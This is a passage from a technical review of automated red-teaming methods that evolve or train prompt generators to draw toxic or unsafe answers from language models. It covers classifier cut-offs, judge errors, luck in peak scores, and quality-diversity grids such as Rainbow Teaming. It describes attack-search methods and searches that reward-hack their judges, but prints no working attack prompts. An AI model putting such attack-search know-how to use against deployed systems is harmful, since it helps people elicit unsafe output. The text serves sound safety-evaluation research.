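A researcher has to choose a cut-off, the score above which an answer counts as toxic. In documentation that ModsysML reproduces, Jigsaw suggested higher cut-offs for filtering training data than for studying harassment, because a low cut-off increases the potential for bias. It described scores between 0.3 and 0.7 as uncertain. Unitary, the company behind the open classifier Detoxify, considered 0.7 a good starting cut-off for that classifier's scores.

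*RealToxicityPrompts*, a 2020 collection of sentence openings for language models to complete, uses a lower threshold. It counts a text as toxic at a score of 0.5 or above, where Perspective rates the text more likely toxic than not. Many later evaluations of language models adopted this threshold.

Most of the elite prompts from *ToxSearch* score below even 0.5. Their scores had a maximum of 0.603, a mean of 0.342, a median of 0.333 and a standard deviation of 0.050. Shelar and Desell don't report how many reached 0.5, but Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, gives an upper bound. A score of 0.5 is 3.16 standard deviations above the mean, so at most $1/(1 + 3.16^2)$ of the prompts, about 9 percent or some 40 prompts, can score that high.

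| Cut-off | Use | Share of the 437 elite prompts that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Counting a text as toxic in *RealToxicityPrompts* | At most about 9 percent |
| 0.7 or 0.9 | Studying harassment | None |
| 0.9 | Holding comments for review on a site with few moderators | None |
| 0.9 or 0.95 | Filtering training data | None |

By Jigsaw's interpretation of the score, only about one in three readers would find the response to a typical elite prompt toxic. Shelar and Desell write that their search drives prompts toward "highly toxic outputs", but these scores don't support that description. EvoTox's scores levelled off at a similar value, about 0.35.

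The low scores don't show that the answers were safe, either. *ToxSearch* started from questions that ask for harmful information, and a model can answer many of them calmly and in full. Those answers would be failures of safety training, but they would barely raise a toxicity score. garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities, has detectors that treat a Perspective score of 1.0 as a hit and 0.0 as none, so a score near zero there can mean a safe answer or a polite but harmful one.

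Using several attributes would preserve more information. *Profiling digital hate* (Kirchmair, Koban and Matthes) combines Perspective's separate scores to measure incivility and intolerance separately. EvoTox also uses several attributes, but it keeps only the highest score and discards which attribute that score came from.

### "Illicit" measures something else

Shelar and Desell used OpenAI's moderation tool instead of Perspective in their 2026 comparison. The tool scores text on thirteen fixed categories, which cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, each with one or two narrower subcategories. Shelar and Desell used only the "illicit" category as the fitness. OpenAI describes it as content that gives advice or instructions on how to commit illicit acts, such as shoplifting.

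The change reverses the ranking of some of the earlier examples. A polite guide to defrauding pensioners should get a high illicit score and a low toxicity score, while a stream of insults should get the reverse. The dangerous medical advice could score low on both, because it is neither rude nor a way of breaking the law. OpenAI's score also measures the classifier's confidence, so a high value means the text probably belongs to the category, not that the crime is serious.

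The prompts that did well in the 2026 study fit this description. In one version of the search, the high scorers were mainly about cyber abuse and fraud, subjects on which a helpful, polite answer earns high fitness. The fifty best prompts in a typical run of that version had an average fitness of about 0.80, compared with a maximum of 0.603 in *ToxSearch*. This difference doesn't show that the newer search found more toxic answers, because the numbers measure different properties and come from different classifiers.

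The illicit-advice score is closer to measuring what people usually mean by a dangerous answer and the toxicity score is closer to measuring abuse, so neither is better for every purpose. Because the software is still called ToxSearch, a reader who sees only its name and a fitness value could easily mistake an illicit-advice score for a toxicity score.

### Silent updates and the end of Perspective

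A score also depends on the version of the classifier that produced it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without giving the versions public numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. Rescoring the same answers also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in a well-known toxicity benchmark.

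OpenAI's tool has a similar weakness, because Shelar and Desell called it through the name "omni-moderation-latest", which always points to OpenAI's current model. They acknowledge that this model can change, but treat its scores as fixed for the period of their experiments. Forty runs with species, at a median of 18 to 22 hours each on one graphics processor, would take about a month if run one after another. If OpenAI updated the model during that time, a difference between two versions of the search could have come from the classifier. Shelar and Desell suggest using a moderation tool with a fixed version in future work.

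Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. The company explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and won't help users move to another service.

After that date, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective score or produce a new one. To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the results for 5.9 million texts. Since Perspective has no version numbers, they recorded the time of each request. The archive will let researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts.

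An archive of old scores isn't enough to repeat an evolutionary search, because each run produces new prompts and answers that must be scored before the search can continue. Even from the same 100 starting questions, a repeat of *ToxSearch* would need thousands of new scores. Researchers who saved the answers from earlier runs can still rescore them before the classifier shuts down, which would show how far its scores have drifted.

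Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a replacement. The two that matter most for these searches are a fixed version that others can cite and a clear statement of what the score measures and where it stops being valid. They found no available classifier that meets both. Detoxify is open, but Unitary trained it on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it also scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that check text against a written policy, so the definition of harm depends on the user who writes the policy. Researchers seldom track changes to the policy's wording.

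For now, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with clear versions. An open classifier would let another laboratory repeat a search using exactly the same scoring scale, though the classifier would also make the same errors.

Their paper argues a position and doesn't test any of the alternatives. They also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, including evaluations of its bias. No comparable evidence exists for its closed competitors. A search that moves from Perspective to OpenAI's tool therefore replaces measured biases with mostly unmeasured ones.

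## What happens to the score when a search maximises it

A toxicity classifier can be accurate on ordinary text and still mislead at the top of a search. A search keeps the prompts with the highest scores, and a toxic answer is only one of the things that can raise a score. A prompt's score has three parts:

$$s = t + n + e$$

Here $t$ is the average toxicity of the target model's answers to the prompt, $n$ is how far the one scored answer departs from that average, and $e$ is the classifier's error on that answer. A tester wants prompts with a high $t$, but the search selects on $s$ alone, so it also collects prompts with a high $n$ or $e$. In a random sample of prompts, $n$ averages out and classifier errors occur at their usual rate, but among the highest scorers both mostly raise the score.

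### False alarms among the top scorers

Suppose a target model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are toxic. The classifier flags 90 percent of the toxic answers and 5 percent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It flags 18 toxic and 49 harmless answers, and classifies 949 of the 1,000 correctly, or 95 percent. Suppose also that flagged answers score above all the others and that the toxic and harmless ones are evenly mixed among them. The table compares 50 answers drawn at random with the 50 that score highest.

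| | Random 50 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | 1 | 13 |
| Harmless answers | 49 | 37 |
| Answers the classifier gets wrong | 2 or 3 | 37 |

The same classifier correctly labels 95 percent of the random sample but only 27 percent of the top 50. A better ranking wouldn't help much, because even if all 18 flagged toxic answers came first, the other 32 answers in the top 50 would be harmless.

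The result depends heavily on how common toxic answers are. If 200 of the 1,000 were toxic, only about 9 of the top 50 would be harmless. So false alarms take up more of the top places when the target model rarely gives toxic answers, which is also when a tester most needs a search to find them.

The 1,000 answers in this example are fixed, but an evolutionary search also breeds new prompts from the ones that produced false alarms. If an answer scores high only because it names a minority group, the offspring of its prompt will probably ask about the same group, and their answers will be scored too high for the same reason. After a few generations, much of the population may descend from a single prompt whose answer the classifier misjudged.

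Samvelyan and colleagues developed Rainbow Teaming, a quality-diversity search for prompts that draw unsafe answers. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an early version judged each answer with a reward model, which in effect sorted answers into safe and unsafe. The search found prompts that exploited weaknesses in the reward model instead of the target model. The team replaced the reward model with a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them, which was harder to exploit.

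This problem is an example of reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, defines as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or quirks instead of improving the intended outcome. The survey recommends that researchers report whether the behaviour persists once they close the loophole. For a toxicity search, a simple version of this test would be to replace the group's name in each top answer with a neutral word and rescore the answer.

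### How judges do on outputs that a search has selected

The largest recent test of this problem is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). It examines language-model judges, which many safety tests now use instead of a toxicity classifier to decide whether an answer is harmful. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the target model in *ToxSearch*. They used plain requests and four automated attack methods. One judge screened the results, and people then labelled 6,642 of the answers it flagged.

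By the paper's counts, the human labellers found 1,437 of these answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78 percent of the judge's alarms were false. (The paper attaches the 78 percent to the harmful answers, but it also describes the ratings as thinning out from harmless to harmful, which fits the counts.)

The researchers then tried four other safety judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful. On average the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Changing the cut-off didn't help. For one judge, the probability of scoring a random harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack method, where 0.5 is chance.

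This test was hard because people labelled only answers that a judge had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The same judges would score much better on all the answers. But the top results of a search are also flagged answers, so the hard test is the relevant one. It doesn't cover harmful answers that the first judge missed.

These figures don't apply directly to *ToxSearch* or EvoTox, because the labellers rated how far an answer complied with a harmful request, not how rude it was, and because Perspective is a different kind of program from these judges. Nobody has published a comparable audit of Perspective's highest scores in an evolutionary search.

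Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as the attacks progressed, so more optimisation didn't reliably produce more harmful answers.

The other study concerns Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request and keeps the answer that a judge rates as most harmful. The researchers corrected each method's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of answers it flags as harmful that people confirm are harmful. For example, a reported success rate of 90 percent with a precision of 20 percent would become 18 percent. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Evolutionary searches are more selective about what they try, but they also generate many candidates and keep those with the highest scores.

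Style is one likely source of such errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that starting an answer with an apology could shift judges' preferences by up to 98 percent. A search can find a quirk of that size even if nobody knows about it beforehand, because every prompt that triggers it gets a better score.

### How much of a peak is luck

Even a perfect classifier would leave the problem of luck, because these searches score only one answer per prompt. Imagine 1,000 prompts that are all equally effective. Each has a true mean of 0.30, and repeated answers to the same prompt vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected best score is

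$$E[s_{\max}] = \mu + \sigma z_n = 0.30 + 0.05 \times 3.24 \approx 0.46$$

where $z_n$ is the expected largest value among $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, about 3.24 for 1,000 draws. The 50 highest-scoring prompts would average about 0.40. If the target model answered those 50 again, the new scores would average 0.30, because no prompt in the example is better than any other.

The expected peak also rises with the number of prompts scored, from about 0.43 for 100 prompts to 0.46 for 1,000 and 0.49 for 10,000. A search that scores more prompts will therefore tend to reach a higher peak even if it has learned nothing, so peak scores are comparable only between searches that scored the same number of prompts.

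Real prompts do differ. If their true means also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of repeated answers, then the best estimate of a prompt's true mean after one score $s$ is

$$\hat{t} = \mu + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_n^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

With both standard deviations at 0.05, the fraction is one half. A prompt that scored 0.46 then has an expected true mean of 0.38, halfway between its score and the average. If repeated answers to the same prompt varied less, the expected true mean would be closer to the score.

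No one can yet apply this formula to *ToxSearch*, because Shelar and Desell didn't measure how much repeated answers to the same prompt vary. They report a standard deviation of 0.050 for their 437 elite prompts, but this describes differences between prompts and matches the figure in the example only by coincidence. Real scores also may not follow a bell curve. If a prompt usually draws a mild answer and occasionally a highly toxic one, the highest single scores will exaggerate its typical effect even more.

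Luck also raises the elite scores a little because, when the same prompt appeared in several of the ten runs, they kept its highest score. All ten runs began with the same 100 questions, so a starting question could have had as many as ten scores. With the numbers above, the best of ten scores for a prompt with a true mean of 0.30 would be about 0.38. Some of the later drop in score when other models answered the elite prompts may come from this selection rather than from differences between the models.

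When a high score is due to luck rather than classifier error, the target model did write an answer as toxic as the score indicates. For a developer worried about rare failures, a single answer that scored 0.46 may be reason enough to act. But it doesn't show that the prompt's wording is better than that of a prompt that scored 0.40.

### The refusal penalty

The versions of the search with species try to correct for refusals that score high:

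$$\hat{f}_{\text{penalised}}(p) = 0.85\,\hat{f}(p)$$

In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) detect refusals by looking for short phrases such as "can't help" or "not able to provide". They say they wanted to discourage refusals without removing the refused prompts from the search.

A 15 percent reduction rarely changes the order of two prompts, because it does so only when the other answer scores more than 85 percent as high as the refusal. Suppose one prompt draws a refusal that scores 0.30, while another draws polite, usable instructions for something harmful, which score 0.05. After the penalty, the refusal has a fitness of 0.255, still about five times that of the harmful answer, so the search ranks the prompt that the target model handled correctly higher. To reverse the order, the multiplier would have to be below about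 0.17 instead of 0.85.

There is a reasonable case for penalising refusals only mildly. A refused prompt may be one rewording away from one that draws a toxic answer, and if refusals scored zero, a search against a model that refuses most of the starting questions would have few prompts to breed from. This justifies keeping refused prompts in the population, perhaps in a separate group, but not ranking them above prompts that got an answer.

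Matching phrases also produces mistakes. A rule that looks for "can't help" would lower the score of an insult claiming that some group of people "can't help being stupid". The later rule should make fewer such mistakes because it uses fixed patterns and a limit on length.

With OpenAI's "illicit" score as the fitness, the harmful instructions should outrank the refusal even without a penalty.

### Scoring the finds again

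A tester can remove most of the luck from the top scores by sampling again. After the search, the target model answers each top prompt several more times, and the average of the new scores replaces the old score. The average has to exclude the original score because selection inflated it. If a prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of ten new scores has a standard error of about 0.016. Doing this for the top 50 prompts takes 500 more answers, half the 1,000 evaluations that Shelar and Desell gave each run in their distributed study.

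Sampling again doesn't correct the classifier's errors. If it overrates the toxicity of respectful answers about a minority group, it will overrate all ten new ones. To detect this, a tester needs a held-out classifier, one not used in the search. The search didn't select for the second classifier's errors, so an answer that only the first one overrates should get a lower score from the second.

The check is weaker when the two classifiers make the same mistakes. Detoxify would be a poor check on Perspective, for example, because Unitary trained it on data from Jigsaw, which makes Perspective. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found many shared mistakes among its judges. One judge's accuracy fell from 54 to 17 percent on the answers that all the other judges got wrong. For some kinds of request, the judges almost all agreed with each other but disagreed with the human labels. Agreement between several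 classifiers is weak evidence unless their makers trained them on different data.

The published *ToxSearch* results include neither check. In January 2026, Shelar named reliance on a single classifier as a limitation and proposed using several. In their later comparison of speciation methods, Shelar and Desell listed repeated sampling and independent safety judgments as future work.

### What human raters made of EvoTox's answers

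EvoTox is the only one of these searches for which people rated some of the results. Corbo and colleagues recruited 30 psychologists and psychotherapists with 2 to 25 years of experience as raters. The researchers randomly drew 30 evolved prompts from the final generations in the archives of all their test sessions, and traced each back to its starting question. The raters saw the target models' answers to both kinds of prompt in mixed order and scored each answer from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Each of two groups of 15 raters judged half of the answers, 15 to evolved prompts and 15 to starting questions.

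The average rating rose from 1.6 for answers to the starting questions to 4.5 for answers to the evolved prompts. The effect size was 0.99, so an evolved prompt's answer almost always got the higher rating. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.42 in one group and 0.43 in the other. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement; values just above 0.4 are usually called "moderate".

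The gap is too large for luck or classifier error to explain. If EvoTox had mainly collected harmless answers that Perspective overrated, the raters would have scored them near 1. Corbo and colleagues also sampled at random from the final generations rather than picking the highest-scoring answers, so the result better represents what the search produces.

The ratings even suggest that Perspective's scores were too low for these answers. EvoTox's scores levelled off at an average of about 0.35, which implies that only about one reader in three would find such an answer toxic. But an average rating of 4.5 means that at most one rating in eight was "not toxic". The comparison is loose, because Corbo and colleagues don't report the Perspective scores of the 30 answers in the survey. Mild answers to the starting questions may also have made the others look worse by contrast, and clinicians may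 be more sensitive to abuse than the average reader.

The survey doesn't show whether higher scores mean worse answers within the evolved group, since the raters compared evolved prompts only with their starting questions. The generated prompts included requests for toxic content from the first rewording, so an early rewording with a low score might have drawn answers that people found nearly as toxic as those to higher-scoring prompts. The sample is small, and all the raters were Western European. Corbo and colleagues don't claim that the result holds in other cultures.

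### Searching with an imperfect score

A defender of these searches can reply that the score only has to guide the search, as long as someone checks the results afterwards. The worked example supports this. A person who reads the 50 top-scoring answers will find about 13 toxic ones, compared with one in 50 answers picked at random. Finding 13 by reading at random would take about 650 answers, so the classifier saves a tester more than nine-tenths of the reading, even though most of its top-scoring answers aren't toxic.

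The reply holds for claims about individual failures, because once people confirm that an answer is toxic, it no longer matters how the search found it. Claims that depend on the scores, such as a peak of 0.73 or one method's advantage over another, need more than a check of a few examples. When two searches are compared by score, the one that exploits the classifier more readily will look better. The number of confirmed failures per 1,000 evaluations would be a fairer way to compare them.

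Checking afterwards also can't recover what the search passed over. The polite, harmful answer that scored 0.05 never became a parent, and no one will read it if people see only the top 50. The evaluations that the search used on descendants of a false alarm are lost too. Checking a few of the highest-scoring prompts during the run would limit that waste, because the tester could remove a false alarm and its descendants before they spread.

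When people can't read everything, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each kind of harmful request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag independently had a 22 percent chance of being right, as in that study overall, the chance of at least one real failure would be $1 - 0.78^5$, or 71 percent, with five flagged answers and 92 percent with ten.

The calculation works only if the alarms are independent. Ten near-copies of one prompt tend to get similar answers, so if the classifier is wrong about one of them, it is probably wrong about all of them. Ten differently worded prompts would be much better evidence, but a search that only maximises the score does not select for different wording.

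## Why a search for the single worst prompt narrows, and how grids of categories keep variety

A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts tends to fill up with variants of the first prompt that works. This loss of variety before the search has found the best solutions is called premature convergence.

### How one family takes over

Suppose a population always holds 100 prompts. In each generation the better half survives, and each survivor produces one slightly altered copy. If one prompt and all its descendants outscore the rest, the family doubles every generation and has 64 members after six. In the seventh generation it fills all 50 surviving places, and after copying, all 100 prompts belong to it.

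Once the family has stayed ahead of the others for seven generations, the search can reach other subjects only by altering this family's prompts, even if it isn't the best family available. That may be why the early fixed-size versions of *ToxSearch*, which settled on one topic, also failed to find toxic answers. Shelar and Desell argue that prompts on less successful topics are worth keeping because crossover can use them when the leading topic stops improving.

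Prompt generators trained by reinforcement learning narrow for a related reason. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) gives the usual training objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the prompt generator and $R(y)$ is the average toxicity score of the target model's answers to the prompt $y$. An average can't exceed its largest member, so a generator does best on this objective by writing its highest-scoring prompt every time. A different prompt with the same score adds nothing, and one with a slightly lower score brings the average down. Repetition is the correct solution to the problem the researchers set.

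*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) compared several generators by sampling 10,000 prompts from each. Against Llama 2 7B, the generator trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, ended up with a single highly toxic prompt. According to the paper, random prompts would vary the most, but few would draw toxic answers. The paper's own method, GFlowNet, trains the generator to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so a prompt that scores 0.4 appears half as often as one that scores 0.8, instead of disappearing.

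### The case for variety

Repairing one weakness in a model leaves the others in place, and safety training needs examples of different failures, so ten near-copies of one prompt are of little use for either purpose. A tester who only wants to know whether a model can exceed some score doesn't need variety and may stop at the first prompt that does it.

The maximum toxicity score doesn't measure how much the prompts differ, and neither does the average. Suppose one search finds ten near-copies that all score 0.60, and another finds ten unrelated prompts that score from 0.50 to 0.60. Both sets have a maximum of 0.60, and the near-copies have the higher average, although the unrelated prompts reveal more ways to elicit toxic output.

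The last premise matters even to a tester who wants only the highest-scoring prompt. A search can reach some high-scoring prompts by building on weaker intermediate ones, which researchers call stepping stones. If it discards the weaker prompts, it loses those routes. The experiments on Rainbow Teaming below give some evidence of how often stepping stones matter.

If all three premises hold, the search needs a goal that rewards difference as well as toxicity.

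### Quality-diversity search and MAP-Elites

In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed abandoning the objective and searching for novelty alone. Applied to toxicity, that would produce a varied collection of mostly harmless prompts. Quality-diversity search pursues both the objective and novelty. Shelar, citing Justin Pugh, Lisa Soros and Stanley (2016), defines it as a search that should produce an archive of solutions that are individually good and collectively diverse.

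Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, state the goal formally. They write $f(x)$ for the fitness of a solution $x$ and $d(x)$ for its descriptor, which records what kind of solution it is. For every description $z$, the search looks for

$$x_z^{*} = \arg\max_{x\,:\,d(x)=z} f(x)$$

which is the best solution of that kind. A prompt therefore competes only with prompts of its own kind.

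The best-known algorithm for this is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. It divides the possible descriptions into a grid, here called a descriptor grid. In each round, as the survey *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) explains, the algorithm alters copies of solutions already in the grid, scores the results and finds the cell each one belongs in. A new solution enters if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the one already there. The solution in a cell is called its elite, so it may have a very low score, unlike an elite in *ToxSearch*.

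In a grid version of the letter game from the background section, fitness is still the number of different letters divided by 26. Each sentence goes into one of four cells, according to its subject (animals or clothing) and its form (statement or question).

| New sentence | Altered from | Cell | Fitness | Outcome | Sum over the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brown dog sat down. | start | animal, statement | 0.46 | fills the cell | 0.46 |
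| A lazy cat sat here. | start | animal, statement | 0.38 | loses to the dog | 0.46 |
| She had a red hat. | start | clothing, statement | 0.27 | fills the cell | 0.73 |
| Who took my red hat? | She had a red hat. | clothing, question | 0.42 | fills the cell | 1.15 |
| The brown dog jumped down. | The brown dog sat down. | animal, statement | 0.54 | replaces the elite | 1.23 |
| He had a red hat. | She had a red hat. | clothing, statement | 0.23 | loses | 1.23 |
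| Who took my lazy brown dog? | Who took my red hat? | animal, question | 0.58 | fills the cell | 1.81 |

The finished grid holds these scores:

| | Statement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Clothing | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The usual measure of such an archive is the QD-Score, the sum of the elites' fitness. Here it is 0.54 + 0.58 + 0.27 + 0.42 = 1.81 out of a possible 4. Coverage, the share of cells that hold a solution, is 100 percent.

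The ordinary search in the background section reached 0.62 with "A lazy brown dog jumped down", a higher score than any in this grid. But its sentences were all statements about animals, so they would fill only one cell, giving a QD-Score of 0.62 and a coverage of 25 percent. The grid's best sentence also descends from the one about the hat, which the ordinary search had discarded. Because this example is invented, it shows only that a discarded sentence may lead to a high-scoring one, not that real searches benefit from keeping such sentences.

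The QD-Score can't replace coverage, because a sum of cell scores doesn't show how many cells are filled. A grid with two cells at 0.90 and two empty cells has a QD-Score of 1.80, the same as a grid with four cells at 0.45.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues say they were the first to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. Their grid pairs ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings, and holds one prompt in each of its 100 cells.

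In each round, the program draws a parent prompt at random from the grid and picks a cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts do badly. The prompt generator, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the parent twice, first for the chosen cell's risk category and then for its attack style. The program discards rewrites that are too similar to the parent, about 24 percent of them.

The target model then answers the new prompt. A judge, again Llama 2 70B, compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell and picks the more unsafe one. It judges each pair several times, with the order swapped, because language models can favour whichever answer comes first. The majority verdict determines which prompt stays in the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons over scores partly because once a prompt reaches a score's fixed maximum, no later prompt can beat it.

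Two other classifiers, GPT-4 and Llama Guard, measured the success rate, which is the percentage of prompts in the finished grid that draw an unsafe answer. After 2,000 rounds, the rate measured by GPT-4 was about 92 percent for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and 98 percent for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, averaged over three runs. The judge's decisions didn't depend on either classifier, although Llama Guard's scores influenced which cells the program tried to fill. People labelled 100 of the prompt and answer pairs as a check. They agreed with each other 83 percent of the time, with GPT-4 81 percent of the time, and with Llama Guard 78 percent of the time.

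That check didn't focus on the cases most likely to fool a classifier. In a separate experiment on requests for help with cyberattacks, an automatic test counted every prompt in the grid as successful, while human experts judged 80 to 94 percent of them successful, depending on the target model.

#### Do stepping stones help?

Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions. One wrote each prompt from scratch, and the other altered prompts already in the grid, but only within their own cells. Both had lower success rates against Llama 2 7B than the full method, which supports the claim that a prompt from one category can lead to a good prompt in another.

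They repeated part of the comparison on a harmless task, finding trivia questions that a model answers wrongly. The full method, which reuses earlier finds, reached an average fitness of 0.91 and covered 97 percent of the grid, compared with 0.79 and 90 percent when it wrote every question from scratch. The two experiments show that moving between cells helps, but not that the grid itself does, because neither compares a grid with an ordinary evolutionary search that has the same number of evaluations.

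#### One prompt in many cells

A grid doesn't guarantee variety, because its categories can overlap. A prompt about online fraud might fit under both fraud and cybercrime, and slight variations of a prompt that works everywhere could fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by turning off the filter that discards close copies of the parent prompt. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 for prompts that share no phrases to 1 for identical prompts.

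| | Success rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 92% | 0.42 |
| Without the filter | 99% | 0.79 |

Without the filter, the search still filled every cell and had a higher success rate, but its prompts were much more alike. The search had converged prematurely despite the grid. Full coverage is therefore weak evidence of variety unless researchers also report how similar the prompts are.

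### What safety training did to the grid

The team then used the prompts as training data. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B, which produced 1,500 prompts, and had a larger model write a safe refusal to each prompt from 12 of the runs. After fine-tuning on these examples, the 7B model gave unsafe answers to 0.3 percent of the prompts from the other three runs, down from 92 percent, as judged by GPT-4.

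When they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, it still reached 39 percent. The training had almost eliminated failures on prompts from the old searches, but a search that adapted to the new model found others. Testing with a fixed list of attacks therefore tends to overstate how much safer a model has become, even when none of the listed prompts appeared in training.

The fall from 92 to 39 percent is still large, and performance on the other reported measures dropped only slightly. Accuracy on a mathematics test went from 22.4 to 21.9 percent, and a helpfulness score went from 0.518 to 0.513.

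### RainbowPlus: more than one prompt per cell

Keeping one prompt per cell throws away other good prompts of the same kind. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold several. In each round, its search writes up to 20 candidates, removes those that are too alike and stores every remaining candidate that scores above 0.6. The score is the probability that a small version of Llama Guard assigns to the answer being unsafe. Scoring each answer on its own takes less computation than comparing it with everything in the cell, but it brings back the fixed scale that Rainbow Teaming had avoided.

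For the target model Ministral 8B, the abstract reports 10,418 prompts against Rainbow Teaming's 100 and a success rate of 95.55 percent against 54.36, but the two higher figures come from different versions of the method. The version that stores everything produced the 10,418 prompts (an average over six sets of starting questions) and had a success rate of 87.39 percent in the comparison where Rainbow Teaming had 54.36. The version that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell reached 95.55 percent. Rainbow Teaming's 100 is the number of cells, so it could not have stored more.

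Picking the best of many prompts doesn't explain the whole advantage. Dang and colleagues also tested the median-scoring prompt in each cell, and these prompts succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 36 to 47 percent for Rainbow Teaming. However, their Rainbow Teaming runs had 1,000 rounds instead of the original 2,000, and their prompt generator was a 3-billion-parameter model instead of Llama 2 70B. They measured success with a Llama Guard model, and the search had optimised against a smaller model of the same family, so the two probably share some errors.

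The two methods produced about equally varied prompts, with one minus Self-BLEU around 0.84 for both, but Dang and colleagues calculated this score for one prompt per cell because the full calculation takes too long. The number of distinct failures that the 10,418 prompts represent is unknown.

The choice of target model mattered more than any of these changes. RainbowPlus succeeded on 98 percent of a fixed list of 400 harmful requests against the open model Starling 7B, and on 6 percent against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano.

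### Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming: generators trained for their cells

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained prompt generators instead of evolving individual prompts. Their grid combines 14 risk categories from Llama Guard with 11 attack styles, for 154 cells. Four small generators share the attack styles between them. When the program asks a generator for a prompt with risk category $c$ and style $s$, the reward is

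$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the target model's answer. The three factors are the probability that the answer falls in the requested category, the probability that the prompt has the requested style, and the answer's score. Because the reward is their product, a prompt with a high-scoring answer still gets a low reward if it belongs in another cell. For example, factors of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 give a reward of only 0.081.

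Wang and colleagues' toxicity score, $r(x,y)$, is Llama Guard's probability that the answer is unsafe, so even a polite answer can score high.

The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column comes from dividing the QD-Score by the approximate number of filled cells.

| Method | QD-Score | Coverage | Average score per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question sets | 6.6 | 11% | 0.39 |
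| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 | 40% | 0.52 |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 | 58% | 0.72 |
| GFlowNet | 80.2 | 74% | 0.70 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2 | 96% | 0.69 |

Averaged over three target models, the new method improved on GFlowNet by 26 percent in QD-Score and 28 percent in coverage. The average scores of the three trained methods are nearly equal, so this advantage comes almost entirely from filling more cells. Against Gemma 2 9B, the new method's average score was lower than GFlowNet's, about 0.62 compared with 0.67. The lower average isn't a defect, since the additional cells may be the hard ones, but whether the prompts are more effective, as the paper claims, depends on what "effective" means.

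REINFORCE collapsed to one prompt in the 2024 experiment, but it filled 58 percent of the cells in Wang and colleagues' experiment. They started it from a generator with varied output and penalised it for drifting too far from that generator, so collapse isn't inevitable in practice.

Rainbow Teaming fills every cell of its own grid, so its 40 percent looks odd. Differences in labeling may explain part of the gap. Rainbow Teaming assigns each prompt to the cell that the prompt generator was asked to fill. Wang and colleagues instead had Llama Guard label the risk category from the answer and GPT-4.1 label the style from the prompt. If a rewrite lacks the requested style, Rainbow Teaming still counts the requested cell as filled, while this procedure leaves it empty.

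The labels depend on a model, so Wang and colleagues relabelled the attack styles with an independent one. The QD-Score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 102.2 to 96.2, and the ranking of the trained methods stayed the same. But they kept Llama Guard's safety scores. Llama Guard supplied both the training reward and the final score, so this check can't detect prompts that exploit Llama Guard's errors.

Coverage also counts every filled cell, whatever its score. Against Gemma 2 9B, the original question sets covered 12 percent of the grid with a QD-Score of 2.2, an average of about 0.12 per filled cell. Most of those cells hold prompts that the target model handled safely. To know how many kinds of failure a search found, a reader needs the number of cells above some score.

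### ToxiPrompt: variety first, then toxicity

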